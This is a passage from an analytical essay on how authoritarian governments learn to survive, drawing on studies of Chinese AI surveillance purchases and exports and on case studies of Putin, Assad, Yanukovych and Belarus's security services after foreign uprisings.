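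It is also unclear whether the officials were relying on mental shortcuts. Unrest in one quarter makes unrest in the next more likely, so an official who buys surveillance equipment after a protest may be judging the risk correctly. Purchases fell rapidly afterwards, which could mean that officials' alarm had faded, but could equally mean that the police had bought what they needed.

Open research may have contributed to the technique at an earlier stage, without any police chief reading it. Computer vision, which includes facial recognition, accounted for nearly a third of the AI papers posted in 2020 on the main preprint server. Firms that sell to the Chinese police presumably drew on such work, although Beraja and colleagues did not test this. These papers were technical, but analyses of how rulers keep power could influence governments by a similar route if consultants or companies read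 them and build what they describe.

Beraja and colleagues also looked at firms whose first security contract came from a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these firms released about ten more software products (with a standard error of about four) than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, although that finding rests on only 176 export deals among all the firms in the sample.

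### Buying surveillance technology from abroad

Other governments can therefore buy techniques that Chinese agencies paid firms to develop. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) traces this trade from 2008 to 2021. It identifies 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries, using a Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance supplemented by company websites, news reports and a financial database. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

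Beraja and colleagues divided the importers by Polity score, the same rating of democracy that Weyland used, and counted countries below 6 as autocracies or weak democracies. These countries bought less surveillance AI overall than mature democracies did, an average of 8.5 deals each compared with 18.2. But they bought slightly more of it from China, 2.2 deals against 1.6, and much less from the United States, 0.8 against 2.4. Countries varied widely around these averages, so the researchers also compared each pair of countries' trade in surveillance AI with their trade in other advanced technology, such as robotics. China's exports of surveillance AI were skewed towards autocracies and weak democracies, while its exports of the other technologies were not.

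Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI from China in years when they had domestic unrest. These imports had not been rising before the unrest, which the researchers take as a sign that unrest caused them. The pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in imports of other advanced technology. Purchases in years of unrest coincided with a wider decline in the quality of the importers' political institutions.

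This extends the Chinese result to many countries, but with rougher data. The deals come mostly from public announcements, so secret sales are missing. Still, companies do announce sales to governments that others may find objectionable. Leaving out American exports, which firms might be most inclined to hide, also barely changed the comparisons between China and other exporters. The count includes sales to private companies, and the data do not record whether buyers used the systems against opponents. A government in trouble may also be turning to China for many things at once, including loans and diplomatic support, but other advanced imports did not rise, which is some evidence against this.

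Like the prefectures, the importers reacted to trouble at home, while the technique came from a supplier. Neither result requires a ruler to have watched another ruler fall, and neither shows how the buyers learned about the product. One deal in the data is listed under the title of a Huawei case study, "Safe City Service Brings the Future to Laos". Such documents are openly available, so any interior ministry can read what the system does. The case study is marketing, not scholarship, but it shows that publicity and sales can spread a technique of control without much help from academics.

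### Responding to danger before it arrives

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that many coups and revolutions never happen because a leader saw the danger and acted first. If they are right, researchers who study only actual upheavals will miss much of what rulers do to survive, because the upheavals that occur are disproportionately those the leader failed to foresee or prevent.

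Their theory concerns the winning coalition, the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. A leader who fears a popular uprising should widen this group and liberalise, while one who fears a coup should purge it and become more autocratic.

To test this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used 7,269 observations, each covering one country in one year, from 162 countries. They measured the size of the winning coalition on a scale from 0 to 1, using expert ratings of factors such as how independent election authorities are and how freely opposition parties can operate. They first estimated each leader's risk of a revolution, a coup or removal from office, based on the previous year's protests, the leader's health and time in office, economic growth and other conditions. They then tested whether these estimated risks or actual upheavals better predicted how the coalition's size changed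 from the year before to two years after.

In a model that included the estimated risks of both a coup and a revolution, a rise of ten percentage points in the risk of a coup was associated with a coalition about 0.037 smaller on a scale from 0 to 1 (standard error 0.005). The same rise in the risk of revolution was associated with a coalition about 0.014 larger (standard error 0.002). An actual coup was associated with a fall of 0.054 in coalition size, also precisely estimated, but an actual revolution had no clear average effect. These changes are small, though they are averages across leaders who changed nothing and leaders who changed a great deal.

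Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's cautious claim, that risks predict institutional change at least as well as events do, is easier to defend than their conclusion that risk shapes institutions more than upheavals do. They compare models using a standard score that rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity. Among their simpler models, the one based on actual events scored slightly better than the one based on risks. When they allowed effects to differ between more and less democratic systems, the model based on risks scored better. Models that used both risks and events scored better than models that used only one.

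The comparison also can't fully separate foresight from experience, because the estimated risks depend partly on the previous year's protests. A leader who responds to "risk" may be responding to crowds he has already seen. The risks are also two political scientists' estimates, not the leaders' own.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also found that a higher risk of removal went with larger changes to institutions among leaders who kept their jobs, but not among those who lost them. They suggest that leaders who ignore a high risk are the ones who fall. That may be right, but the two groups are hard to compare because when a leader falls, some of the later changes are his successor's work.

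The argument still weakens the claim about events, because it implies that rulers often respond to a weak economy, a sick leader or signs of disloyalty, none of which involves anyone's overthrow. Gunitsky also points out that the colour revolutions followed flawed elections, so rulers elsewhere could tell in advance when they were most likely to face protests, and could prepare.

This seems at odds with the Chinese evidence, where purchases followed unrest and rose only slightly before it. One possible reason is that a police department can buy software within months, whereas changing party or election rules takes longer and affects more people. Another is that a prefecture official does not expect local protesters to overthrow the state, while a president who waits for a coup attempt may not survive it.

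A ruler who acts on anticipated risk needs some way to estimate it, and published analysis might provide one. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest that governments could use estimates like theirs to foresee instability in other countries, and an autocrat could in principle use them to assess his own country. But the estimates would probably not help him much. Their first-step models explained less than 10% of the variation that remained after allowing for lasting differences between countries, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect leaders to see dangers that outside analysts miss.

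### Why these studies cannot rank events and publications

These comparisons give good evidence that unrest at home changes what governments buy, and fair evidence that anticipated danger changes how they rule. They give much less evidence about the effects of upheavals abroad. None of them measures exposure to published analysis, such as which ministries held a translated book, which officials attended a lecture on protest control or which police academies taught a foreign article. The studies therefore cannot show whether events or publications influence governments more.

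The measured effect of events may include some effect of publications. Unrest may lead officials to call a supplier, commission a report or read scholarship, and then to buy something. If a statistical model includes only the unrest and the purchase, the estimated effect of unrest will include any part that depended on the reading. A publication might be useless to a ruler until a crisis makes him look for it, and in that case it would make little sense to ask which of the two mattered more.

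To avoid confusing local unrest with national trends, Beraja and colleagues removed from their data on China everything that affected all prefectures equally in the same quarter. This is sound practice for their question, but it would discard most of the influence of an article that every police department in China could read, or of news of a revolution abroad, because either would affect all departments at about the same time. Euromaidan toppled Yanukovych in early 2014, just as their data on unrest begin, and the study cannot show whether the uprising changed what Chinese police bought.

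To measure how publications affect governments, researchers would need cases where some governments or agencies encountered a work before others did. A translation might reach one country years before its neighbours, or one ministry might send its staff on a course that another skipped. Researchers could then compare what the two groups did next, as Hjort and colleagues did with mayors who were and were not invited to a session on tax letters. This would be difficult in autocracies because the agencies most likely to read such work are also the least likely to disclose it.

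## What rulers took from Qaddafi, Mubarak and Ukraine

The reply to the worried researchers rests on a few famous events, for which there are four grades of evidence about individual rulers. A dated public statement shows what a ruler said, though he may not have believed it. An insider's testimony can show what the ruler said in private, if the insider was there. An action that followed an event is harder to fake, but the ruler may have had another reason for it. The rest is rumour, which nobody has traced to a witness. Much reporting on the Kremlin falls between testimony and rumour because it relies on unnamed officials.

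### Qaddafi's death and Putin's return

On 17 March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians in Libya. Russia could have vetoed the resolution, but President Dmitry Medvedev ordered his diplomats to abstain. Putin, then prime minister, called the resolution defective and the Western air strikes a crusade, and Medvedev publicly rebuked him for using that word. *Moscow’s Perspectives on War in Libya* (Cimmino, 2011) described the quarrel two weeks after the vote, when some Russians thought it was staged. Andrei Kolesnikov argued in the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* that the two men were playing good cop and bad cop to make Medvedev look moderate before the 2012 presidential election. That looks less likely now, since Putin ran instead. Putin's remark shows that he opposed the war, but not how he thought a ruler should hold power.

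Libyan fighters killed Qaddafi on 20 October. The following Wednesday, Putin told a campaign meeting that nobody could watch the footage without disgust. According to Dawn, he blamed the world's broadcasters for showing it and dismissed the conduct of Nato and the killers as "a separate subject". *Putin Disgusted by Gadhafi Death Images*, in The Moscow Times, also describes him as stopping short of any political statement. These reports show that Putin disliked the footage and wanted broadcasters to be more careful with it, but they don't record him drawing a lesson about his own survival that week.

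The better-known story is that Putin watched the footage again and again. In the American television documentary *Putin's Road to War* (Frontline, 2022), the journalist Julia Ioffe says that he did, and that for some time he could talk about little else. Evan Osnos of the *New Yorker* says in the same film that Putin kept returning to the fall of Libya. Neither explains how they know, and the story remains a rumour until somebody names a witness. Ioffe also says that Putin compulsively rewatches the evening news to see how he looks, so the story would be in character, but that also makes it easy to believe and repeat.

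The lesson people usually draw from Qaddafi's death comes from Mikhail Zygar, a Russian journalist who wrote a book about Putin's court. In his telling, Putin noticed that nobody touched Qaddafi while he was a pariah, and that he lost his power and his life once he had opened up to the West. This is Zygar's reconstruction, not a quotation from Putin. *Trump, Putin, and the New Cold War* (Osnos, Remnick and Yaffa, 2017), an investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 American election, also describes how Putin saw the war in Libya. As relayed in Relman's *The US intervention in Libya was a key turning point for Putin*, he thought it followed a standard Western method of stirring up protests, giving them diplomatic support and sending in aircraft if that failed. Zygar's lesson is about foreign policy. A ruler who accepted it might keep his distance from the West, but it would not tell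 him how to handle a crowd or a disloyal general.

Qaddafi's death cannot have driven Putin's decision to return to the presidency, which he announced on 24 September 2011, nearly four weeks before Qaddafi died.

Zygar himself made a more careful claim. In the interview transcript *Mikhail Zygar* (Frontline, 2017), he says that Putin returned to the presidency because of the Arab uprisings as a whole. By his account, Putin persuaded Medvedev that the uprisings were part of a global conspiracy, that the Americans wanted a revolution in Russia next, and that only Putin could save the country. The timing fits, since Mubarak had fallen in February 2011. But Putin wanted Medvedev's job when he made this argument. Zygar adds that a second term would have made Medvedev the real president and allowed him to get rid of Putin, which was reason enough for Putin to come back. Zygar's account does not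 show whether the uprisings frightened Putin or only gave him an argument to use with Medvedev.

Zygar can also misread Putin. In the same interview he said that Putin "doesn't want to conquer more territories", but less than five years later Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine.

Russia became more repressive after Qaddafi died, but mass protests at home came in between. In December 2011 claims of fraud in a parliamentary election set off the largest demonstrations in Moscow since 1991, with more than 100,000 people by one opposition politician's count. The authorities responded with searches, arrests and, in July 2012, the foreign agents law. According to Zygar, officials thought the American ambassador and the State Department had organised the protests. The protests are enough to explain the law, whether or not the footage from Libya also influenced officials.

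Other explanations come from Putin's own past. An essay in The New York Review of Books traces his aversion to protest to Dresden in 1989, where he was a KGB officer when a crowd ransacked the files of the East German secret police. Zygar points to 1996, when Putin was a deputy to Anatoly Sobchak, the mayor of St Petersburg. Sobchak agreed to live television debates with a former colleague, did badly and lost the mayoral election by about one percentage point. His whole team lost their jobs. Zygar says that Putin has never taken part in a debate since. This lesson is much more specific than anything he is supposed to have learned from Qaddafi.

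North Korea's reaction to Libya is easier to document, because its government announced it. In March 2011, while Qaddafi was still in power, the foreign ministry said the agreement under which Libya gave up its nuclear programme had been a way of disarming the country before attacking it. State media returned to the subject after North Korea's nuclear test in January 2016, naming both Qaddafi and Saddam Hussein. North Korea had decided to acquire nuclear weapons years before Libya was attacked, and had tested devices in 2006 and 2009. Libya may have strengthened its resolve to keep them, and certainly gave it a good argument for doing so.

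### Mubarak and the governments that watched him fall

Accounts conflict on what Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, concluded from the revolts in Tunisia and Egypt. In an interview published on 31 January 2011, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that Syria was stable and "outside of this". Qantara's *Bashar al-Assad’s Pyrrhic victory and the arrogance of power* places the remark after two strongmen had fallen, but Mubarak did not resign until eleven days after the interview was published. When Assad dismissed the revolts, Tunisia's had succeeded but the outcome of Egypt's was still unknown.

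David Lesch, an American historian who came to know Assad in the mid-2000s, told the Global Observatory that Assad had commissioned three reports from his security services on whether the uprisings would reach Syria. All three concluded that they would not. Assad was 45, the overthrown rulers were in their seventies and eighties, and he thought his hostility to Israel and the United States made him popular. When protests began in March, Lesch says, the ruling circle was "absolutely shocked". The representativeness heuristic Weyland describes leads rulers to see a distant revolution as a sign of danger at home, but surface features such as a ruler's age seem to have reassured Assad.

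The political scientist Steven Heydemann gives a different account in *Syria and the Future of Authoritarianism* (2013). He cites the Syrian scholar Hassan Abbas, who said that Assad formed a special committee in February 2011. The committee concluded that the Tunisian and Egyptian governments fell because they had not crushed the protests immediately. When the first major protest broke out in the southern city of Deraa on 18 March, security forces began shooting almost at once.

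Both accounts could be true, since a government that expects no revolt may still plan for one. But each rests on the word of one man outside the government. The shooting does not settle the matter, because Assad's family already knew how to crush a revolt. If Abbas is right, Assad learned from Egypt when to use force. Lesch calls stamping out unrest an automatic response in Syria. According to an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Assad, whose inner circle included an aged clique from his father's time, was following the example of his father, Hafez al-Assad, who destroyed much of the city of Hama in 1982 to end an Islamist revolt.

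The Syrian government later learned techniques from its allies and from the war. Heydemann reports that from mid-2012 hundreds, perhaps thousands, of pro-government militia fighters trained in Iran. Advisers from Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, taught Syrian commanders crowd control and urban warfare. After conscripts and junior officers defected, the government found new ways to monitor its soldiers and control their movements. Heydemann argues that in such crises Arab rulers mostly did more of what had worked for them before, rather than becoming inventive.

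In *Authoritarian Learning and Authoritarian Resilience* (2011), Heydemann and Reinoud Leenders had argued more broadly that protesters had the advantage at first because people in one country could copy slogans and tactics from another. Governments that faced protests later had time to adapt to those tactics and to judge which way the region and foreign powers were moving. Several became convinced that repression was their best option and that the chances of a successful uprising were shrinking. On this account, part of what they learned from the earlier cases was how much repression other countries would tolerate.

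The surviving rulers did not all draw the same conclusion from Mubarak's fall, however. In 2013 Heydemann contrasted the limited concessions of Jordan, Kuwait and Morocco with the more coercive approach of Algeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. He attributed the difference to the resources each government had at home and abroad.

Some scholars doubt that much of this was learning. *How Arab Authoritarian Regimes Learned to Defeat Popular Protests* (Lynch 2016) summarises a workshop where more than a dozen scholars debated the question. Governments across the region cleared public squares and described protesters as foreign agents or drug-addled criminals in strikingly similar language. But Thomas Richter and André Bank pointed out that many of these tactics would occur to any competent politician, and Arab governments already knew how to jail opponents and censor newspapers.

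Other participants thought governments did learn more specific things. Governments had long spied on dissidents, for example, but had to learn how to infiltrate social media. Leenders described rulers combining foreign and domestic practices and adapting them to local conditions. Jonathan Powell and Curtis Bell found that coups abroad often prompt threatened leaders to repress in advance. This is better evidence that rulers respond to events abroad, although it concerns coups and not popular revolutions.

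In March 2011, the month after Mubarak resigned, the Gulf monarchies authorised military intervention through the Gulf Cooperation Council to put down mass protests in Bahrain. According to Arab Center Washington DC's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Autocrats*, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia justified the crackdown by pointing to Iran. Protesters in Bahrain had tried to copy the encampment in Cairo's Tahrir Square, so the monarchs may have had Mubarak's fate in mind. But the revolt was against one of their own members, and they would probably have reacted to it anyway. At Lynch's workshop, Sean Yom described what followed as deliberate cooperation, in which the monarchies shared policies, money and technical help.

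Soon after Mubarak fell, the Egyptian authorities prosecuted foreign organisations that worked on democracy and human rights, and in 2013 a court convicted 43 of their employees. A 2017 law restricted or banned most of what domestic organisations did, and an amended version from 2019 forbids opinion polls without official approval. These measures suggest that Egypt's later rulers thought Mubarak had given society too much freedom. However, the Arab Center counts at least 50 countries that have passed laws against civil society groups, and most of them had not seen a ruler fall as Mubarak did. The evidence for Egypt shows only that officials took these actions after his fall, and includes no testimony about why.

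### Russia after the Orange Revolution and the Euromaidan

Ukraine provides better evidence. Zygar dates Putin's fear of an American plot to the Orange Revolution of 2004. Stephen Hadley, who became President George W. Bush's national security adviser in 2005, says in the Frontline film that Putin concluded that the United States and its intelligence services had set out to install anti-Russian governments on his borders. Hall (2023) finds in *Learning from External Failure* that the Orange Revolution contributed directly to "preventive counter-revolutions" in Belarus and Russia. In 2005 Kremlin officials helped to create Nashi, a youth movement that could put loyal crowds on the streets, and in January 2006 Putin signed a law that gave officials more control over non-governmental organisations, especially those with foreign funding. Both measures suited a government that thought foreign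 money and young demonstrators had defeated its ally's chosen successor.

But some of Putin's most important changes had begun earlier. He announced the end of direct elections for regional governors in September 2004, after the siege of a school in Beslan and two months before crowds gathered in Kyiv. He had started taking control of television in 2000. Zygar insists that there was no plan behind it. In his account, Putin's team first took a hostile channel out of revenge, from an owner who had backed his opponents, and learned from that success how much easier life was without it.

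Rulers' alarm also seems to fade. In Zygar's account, Putin stopped fearing an American-backed revolution when Bush's popularity collapsed after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and felt secure enough to hand the presidency to Medvedev. He became fearful again after 2014, and relaxed when Donald Trump won the White House. The first part of this account is hard to reconcile with Putin's angry attack on American power in his Munich speech of February 2007. But if Zygar is even partly right, the effect of an event like the Orange Revolution depends on whether the ruler still feels threatened, although new laws and institutions stay in place after he calms down.

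The political scientist Vladimir Gel'man, whom Hall cites in his *Introduction*, argues that the Kremlin responded to street protests in Russia in 2011 and 2012 by copying what its ally Belarus had done against demonstrators in 2010. Belarus had by then been adjusting its methods for a decade, and Hall describes it as a testing ground for the Kremlin.

The Euromaidan drew a larger response. By Zygar's account, the Kremlin began preparing a plan during the protests because officials expected Yanukovych to fall and feared that Nato warships might then enter the Crimean port of Sevastopol. Russia seized Crimea within weeks of his flight, a mostly strategic reaction concerned with territory and alliances. At home, pro-Kremlin groups merged into the anti-Maidan movement, which marched in Moscow in February 2015, a year after Yanukovych fell. Hall calls the movement a lesson drawn directly from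 the Kyiv protests, and its name makes that hard to dispute. In 2016 Putin also created a National Guard under his former bodyguard, Viktor Zolotov, though officials could have wanted one for reasons unrelated to the protests.

Russian officials copied the technique behind the anti-Maidan from the Maidan itself. They had seen that a determined crowd could hold a city centre, and they organised one of their own. The technique was simple, though, and anyone could have seen it on television.

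Russian officials blamed these revolutions on a foreign plot, and Putin reportedly believed that people do not come out into the streets unless somebody pays or directs them. Scholars had been writing for years about flawed elections, divided elites and the weakness of the overthrown governments. Whatever influence this work had in the Kremlin, it did not displace the belief in a foreign plot. This also supports the publications claim, but officials may blame foreigners in public while privately working from a better explanation. Russian leaders may also have ignored analyses of why revolutions succeed and still been interested in a practical account of how to stop one.

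### Yanukovych learns from 2004

Yanukovych thought Kuchma had been too lax, so within his first 100 days as president in 2010 he weakened parliament, brought the courts closer to himself and gave people from his own clan positions of power. He also thought Kuchma's lack of a dominant party had been a mistake. An interviewee told Hall that when officials offered Yanukovych examples of European practice, he would reply, "That's great, but what about Russia."

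Hall uses work by the political scientist Henry Hale to explain why the Russian model was a poor fit for Ukraine. In what Hale calls patronal politics, people pursue power through personal chains of reward and punishment that run from a patron down to his clients. Russia and Belarus each have a single pyramid of these chains, with the president at the top. Ukraine had several, each with its own patron. Putin could rule through one network because the others were already weak. But the rivals Yanukovych cut off still had the means to hurt him, and they used them during the Euromaidan.

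Yanukovych had first-hand experience of the Orange Revolution, a strong motive to understand it and six years to think it over, and he still misread it. He needed an explanation of how Russia and Ukraine differed, which is the sort of thing political scientists publish. The lesson he thought he had learned led him to shut people out, and their defection made his position worse, though this may not be what ruined him. Zygar thinks that the protests had destroyed his popularity and that he would have lost the next election anyway, and a more generous president might have fallen to the same crowds.

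According to Hall, Petro Poroshenko, who became president of Ukraine after the Euromaidan protests and Viktor Yanukovych's fall, still learned from earlier Ukrainian governments' success in controlling power. Hall also lists Ukraine's restrictive 2017 legislation on non-governmental organisations as a probable copy of Russia's foreign agents law.

### Ceaușescu's execution

Soldiers shot the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu and his wife on 25 December 1989, and television stations around the world showed their bodies. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire and had been a friend of Ceaușescu, was reportedly shaken by the pictures. In April 1990 he announced the end of one-party rule. But he had other reasons to make concessions, because the Cold War was ending and Western governments that had supported him were losing interest.

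Saddam Hussein is said to have made his security chiefs watch the film of Ceaușescu's execution and to have tightened his control afterward. That story is hearsay, like the one about Putin and the Qaddafi footage. Chinese leaders were reportedly alarmed too, but they had sent the army against protesters in Beijing in June 1989, six months before the execution, so it could at most have reinforced a choice they had already made.

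### The falls of Hasina and Assad

Two rulers who relied on force fell in 2024. Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, fled to India on 5 August after her security forces had shot hundreds of protesters and the army declined to enforce her curfew. Assad fled to Moscow on 8 December, less than two weeks after rebels began an offensive that his army barely resisted. According to Abbas, Assad's committee had concluded that governments fall because they hesitate to use force. That conclusion had seemed to serve Assad well for 13 years.

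Carnegie Endowment (2024) compares the Syrian army's passivity with the armies' behavior in Egypt and Libya in 2011 and in Algeria and Sudan in 2019. In those four countries, officers already thought the president was breaking his understandings with them or threatening their vital interests, so the armies stopped supporting the system when uprisings came. At least one of these factors seems to have been present in Syria too. Heydemann argued in 2013 that Assad's officers stayed loyal because nearly all of them came from his own Alawite minority and had been chosen so that they would lose a lot by defecting. If he was right, the same arrangement failed eleven years later.

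Other rulers' public reactions to Assad's fall are weak evidence that they learned from it. On 11 December Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, blamed an American and Israeli plan, which resembles Putin's view of the colour revolutions. The same month Egypt's president, Abdel-Fattah el-Sisi, told journalists that he had no blood on his hands and had taken nobody's money. Listeners thought he was distancing himself from Assad, and the remark suggests that he had the comparison in mind. Neither man's remarks point to a change in how he holds power, and evidence of what their security services concluded may not emerge for years, if ever.

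### Motive, technique or justification

The table sorts the main cases by what the event most plausibly gave the ruler.

| Event and ruler | Best evidence | What the event plausibly gave him | Where the technique came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qaddafi's overthrow: Putin | Public statements and a journalist's reconstruction | Some motive, and a justification for distrusting the West | Belarus, and his own experience |
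| Libya's disarmament: North Korea | Public statements | Justification | Its existing weapons programme |
| Mubarak's fall: Assad | Second-hand testimony | Possibly a rule about timing | His father's methods, then Iran and Hezbollah |
| Mubarak's fall: Egypt's later rulers | Actions that followed | Probably motive | Restrictive laws common in many countries |
| Orange Revolution: Putin | Actions and testimony | Motive and justification | Partly the protesters, partly unclear |
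| Euromaidan: Putin | Actions | Motive, justification and a simple technique | The protesters |
| Defeat in 2004: Yanukovych | Actions and interviews | Motive, and a mistaken diagnosis | Russia |

Motive appears in most rows, which fits Weyland's theory. But several of these rulers already had the motive. Putin disliked crowds before 2004, and the Chinese leadership had used troops before Ceaușescu died. In such cases a foreign overthrow makes an existing fear more urgent. It can also help the ruler persuade others, as Putin seems to have done with Medvedev.

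The techniques that rulers took directly from events were crude ones, namely shooting early, keeping the square clear and bringing out a crowd of their own. They learned more demanding skills, such as urban warfare or the policing of a large protest movement, from allies and from practice. Rulers could also have learned technique from published analysis, but none of these accounts shows one doing so. The accounts come mostly from journalists and political scientists who were looking for the influence of events and other governments, so they might have missed an official who read a translated article.

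The falls of Hasina and Assad could also give other rulers a new motive for AI-enabled entrenchment, since both lost power when soldiers stopped defending them. But neither event showed how AI might replace the soldiers.

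## How security services and party researchers study events

Rulers rarely study the overthrow of a foreign government themselves. Before they adopt a new policy at home, someone else usually has to find out what happened, write it up and suggest a response. In Belarus the security service did much of this work, and in China researchers spent more than a decade studying the fall of the Soviet Union.

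### How Hall gathered his evidence

Much of the evidence on Belarus comes from Hall's book. Dukalskis (2024), in *Authoritarian Practices in a Global Age*, reviews the book and describes its sources as media reports, official documents and interviews with experts and insiders in each country it covers. Hall seems to have had especially good access in Belarus, which surprised Dukalskis. Hall identifies interviewees only by codes of letters and numbers, presumably because some would be in danger if their governments recognised them.

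Some of the interviews are stronger evidence than others. A footnote in Hall's *Introduction* cites three interviewees as evidence that Belarusian embassy staff were among the protesters in Kyiv in 2004. They argued that most embassies in Kyiv would have sent people and that Belarusian staff were certainly there. They may well be right, but Hall does not say that any of them saw a Belarusian diplomat in the crowd.

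The H-Soz-Kult reviewer calls the book extremely well researched but also finds "astonishing methodological flaws". The interview codes hide where and when each interview took place, so a reader cannot tell whether someone was describing last month or ten years ago. The reviewer also doubts that Hall did process-tracing, because the chapters do not search for causes in a structured way or present events in sequence. Four countries are a lot for one book, and the reviewer finds the treatment of each cursory.

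Another of the reviewer's complaints matters more for understanding how an event becomes a policy. Hall compares what governments learned from the Orange Revolution, the Arab uprisings and the Euromaidan, but he does not examine in depth how those lessons shaped what the governments did. His evidence is therefore stronger on who talked to whom than on what they said and what resulted.

### Who does the learning

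Hall finds that much of the learning happens below the level of president, where earlier research often concentrated, in security councils, interior ministries, security services and presidential administrations. Officials from these bodies regularly meet their foreign counterparts. After the Arab uprisings, Patrushev visited Egypt and Morocco as well as Algeria to discuss how governments there had fared. During protests in Moldova in 2015 and 2016, interior ministry staff discussed the Euromaidan with the Ukrainian ambassador, whose government had come to power because of it.

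Some of the contact is practical training. The Commonwealth of Independent States' anti-terrorist centre regularly runs exercises on dealing with protesters. Hall notes that the region's governments define terrorism broadly enough to include people who protest in the streets with banners.

The evidence for other links is weaker. Viktar Sheiman, who headed the Belarusian presidential administration, visited China and met Communist Party officials, and a week later Belarus tightened its law on internet access. Hall offers this as an example of learning between presidential administrations. But a government can hardly conceive, draft and pass a law in a week, so Belarus had probably decided on it before the trip. Sheiman may have gone for advice on details, or on something else.

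It is also unclear how senior the learners are. In his introduction, Hall says that the limited evidence points to people at the top of these institutions, and he calls regular meetings between junior staff a supposition. Another chapter treats staff further down the hierarchy as the main actors. The difference matters for published analysis because a mid-level official with a narrow task is more likely than a minister to read a long article about that task.

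Hall argues that rulers and their staff learn as much from their own country's past as from foreign examples. In Russia, regional police officers share information about whether a method used to disperse protests in Moscow would work in a provincial city such as Saransk. The Kremlin also found that heavy-handed policing by regional officers set off more protests in Moscow, so the interior ministry changed its tactics there and in St Petersburg to keep the protests from escalating.

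Governments can also fail to learn from experience. Russian pensioners protested against a reform in 2005, and Hall thinks the government learned too little from those protests before it changed pensions again in 2018 and faced new ones. In Belarus, Lukashenka's government revived a Soviet measure against "social parasites", meaning people without jobs, but taxed them instead of sending them into internal exile. The tax provoked the first nationwide protests since he took office in 1994.

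### The Belarusian dossier and the protests that followed

Hall cites a 2012 article by Elena Korosteleva, a political scientist who has long studied Belarus, as his source for the KDB's 2005 dossier on the colour revolutions. He does not quote the dossier, so his readers cannot tell what it recommended or whether its compilers had read any of the scholarship on the revolutions.

Officials' public statements from the same year suggest how the security services understood those revolutions. In May 2005 Patrushev, who then ran Russia's security service, claimed that foreign money was behind revolutions in the region, and the KDB soon repeated his claims. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL asked the International Republican Institute, an American organisation that trains political parties, about this. The institute's regional director replied that it spent about $500,000 a year on Belarus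 and did not have $5 million. In November the KDB's chairman, Stsiapan Sukharenka, told Reuters that Western states, above all the United States, wanted to change the government at the 2006 election, following the model of the colour revolutions. According to the human rights organisation Viasna (2005), he said that the Americans were working through international and non-state organisations.

The government acted on this view. Human Rights Watch recorded that in 2005 the authorities particularly targeted the Union of Poles in Belarus, which had about 10,000 members. But Korosteleva (2009), in *Was There a Quiet Revolution?*, dates the closure of most politically active organisations to a campaign that ran from 2003 to 2005, which began before both the Orange Revolution and the KDB's dossier.

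If the dossier shared the theory that Sukharenka gave Reuters, it prepared the government for the wrong kind of protest. On the night of the March 2006 election, between 10,000 and 35,000 people gathered in October Square in Minsk, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 after the 2001 election. Korosteleva argues that people came because they were angry about the falsified result and the intimidation before the vote. In her account, the opposition had not organised the protest and nobody had designed it to overthrow the government.

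Korosteleva's account also qualifies Hall's view that the government's mistake was to let the tent city go up. She reports that an average of 150 to 200 people were in the camp at any time. Police blockaded it for five days in freezing weather to keep out food, hot drinks and supporters, and riot police removed it on 24 March. The police arrested between 500 and 1,000 people over those days, and courts sentenced 392 of them. The blockade shows that the government hadn't simply lost its nerve, although the delay gave foreign journalists and diplomats five days to watch.

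Two of Hall's interviewees called the speed and force of the 2010 crackdown a direct lesson from 2006. This is the clearest case in his book of a regime correcting a technique after its own failure. But the police might have reacted violently in 2010 without studying anything. Settling the matter would take an order or a training manual from the years in between.

The next large protests show that a regime might not use what it has learned. In an excerpt from his book posted as *Stephen G. F. Hall's "The Authoritarian International"* (2023), Hall describes the 2017 demonstrations that followed the tax on the unemployed. Before the main protest on 25 March, the KDB announced it had found a militant group called the Belyi Legion and linked it to Pravy Sektor, a right-wing paramilitary group that had been at the Euromaidan. State television ran programmes connecting the Euromaidan with the war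 in eastern Ukraine, intercut with scenes from the wars in Yugoslavia. Hall thinks these programmes were effective in keeping people at home.

But the crackdown was milder than in earlier years, and Hall concludes that the authorities "appear not to have learnt much". His own explanation suggests they had other reasons for holding back. Lukashenka had improved his relations with the European Union and feared depending too heavily on Russia after it annexed Crimea, so he could not risk repeating the scenes of 2010. A scholar who counted only crackdowns would have missed these reasons and concluded that the regime had lost the ability to repress. Hall thinks the restraint led to trouble later, and far larger protests followed in 2020.

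The dossier may also have mattered less to Lukashenka's survival than this history implies. Korosteleva thinks that many Belarusians knowingly supported him because they had learned how to get by, and even do well, under his rule. If so, the 2006 protests failed mainly because too few other people shared the protesters' aims. Finkel and Brudny (2012), in *No more colour! Authoritarian regimes and colour revolutions in Eurasia*, observe that attempts to repeat the revolutions elsewhere in the region failed after 2005. This could be because governments had studied the revolutions, or because the weakest governments had already fallen.

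### "Ninety per cent on Google"

Hall's interviewee remarked that 90 per cent of what to do can be found on Google. Hall calls this a joke in one passage and true in another. He uses it to describe what political scientists call diffusion, in which officials copy what they see other governments do, without necessarily talking to them. He thinks direct talks matter more, and says, for example, that much of the Kremlin's first effort to prevent a colour revolution came from dialogue with Belarus.

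Dukalskis accepts that Hall has some evidence for this, but notes that Hall never explicitly tests the two explanations against each other and sometimes treats them as complementary. Testing them would require finding officials who had the public information but no contact with the government they were copying.

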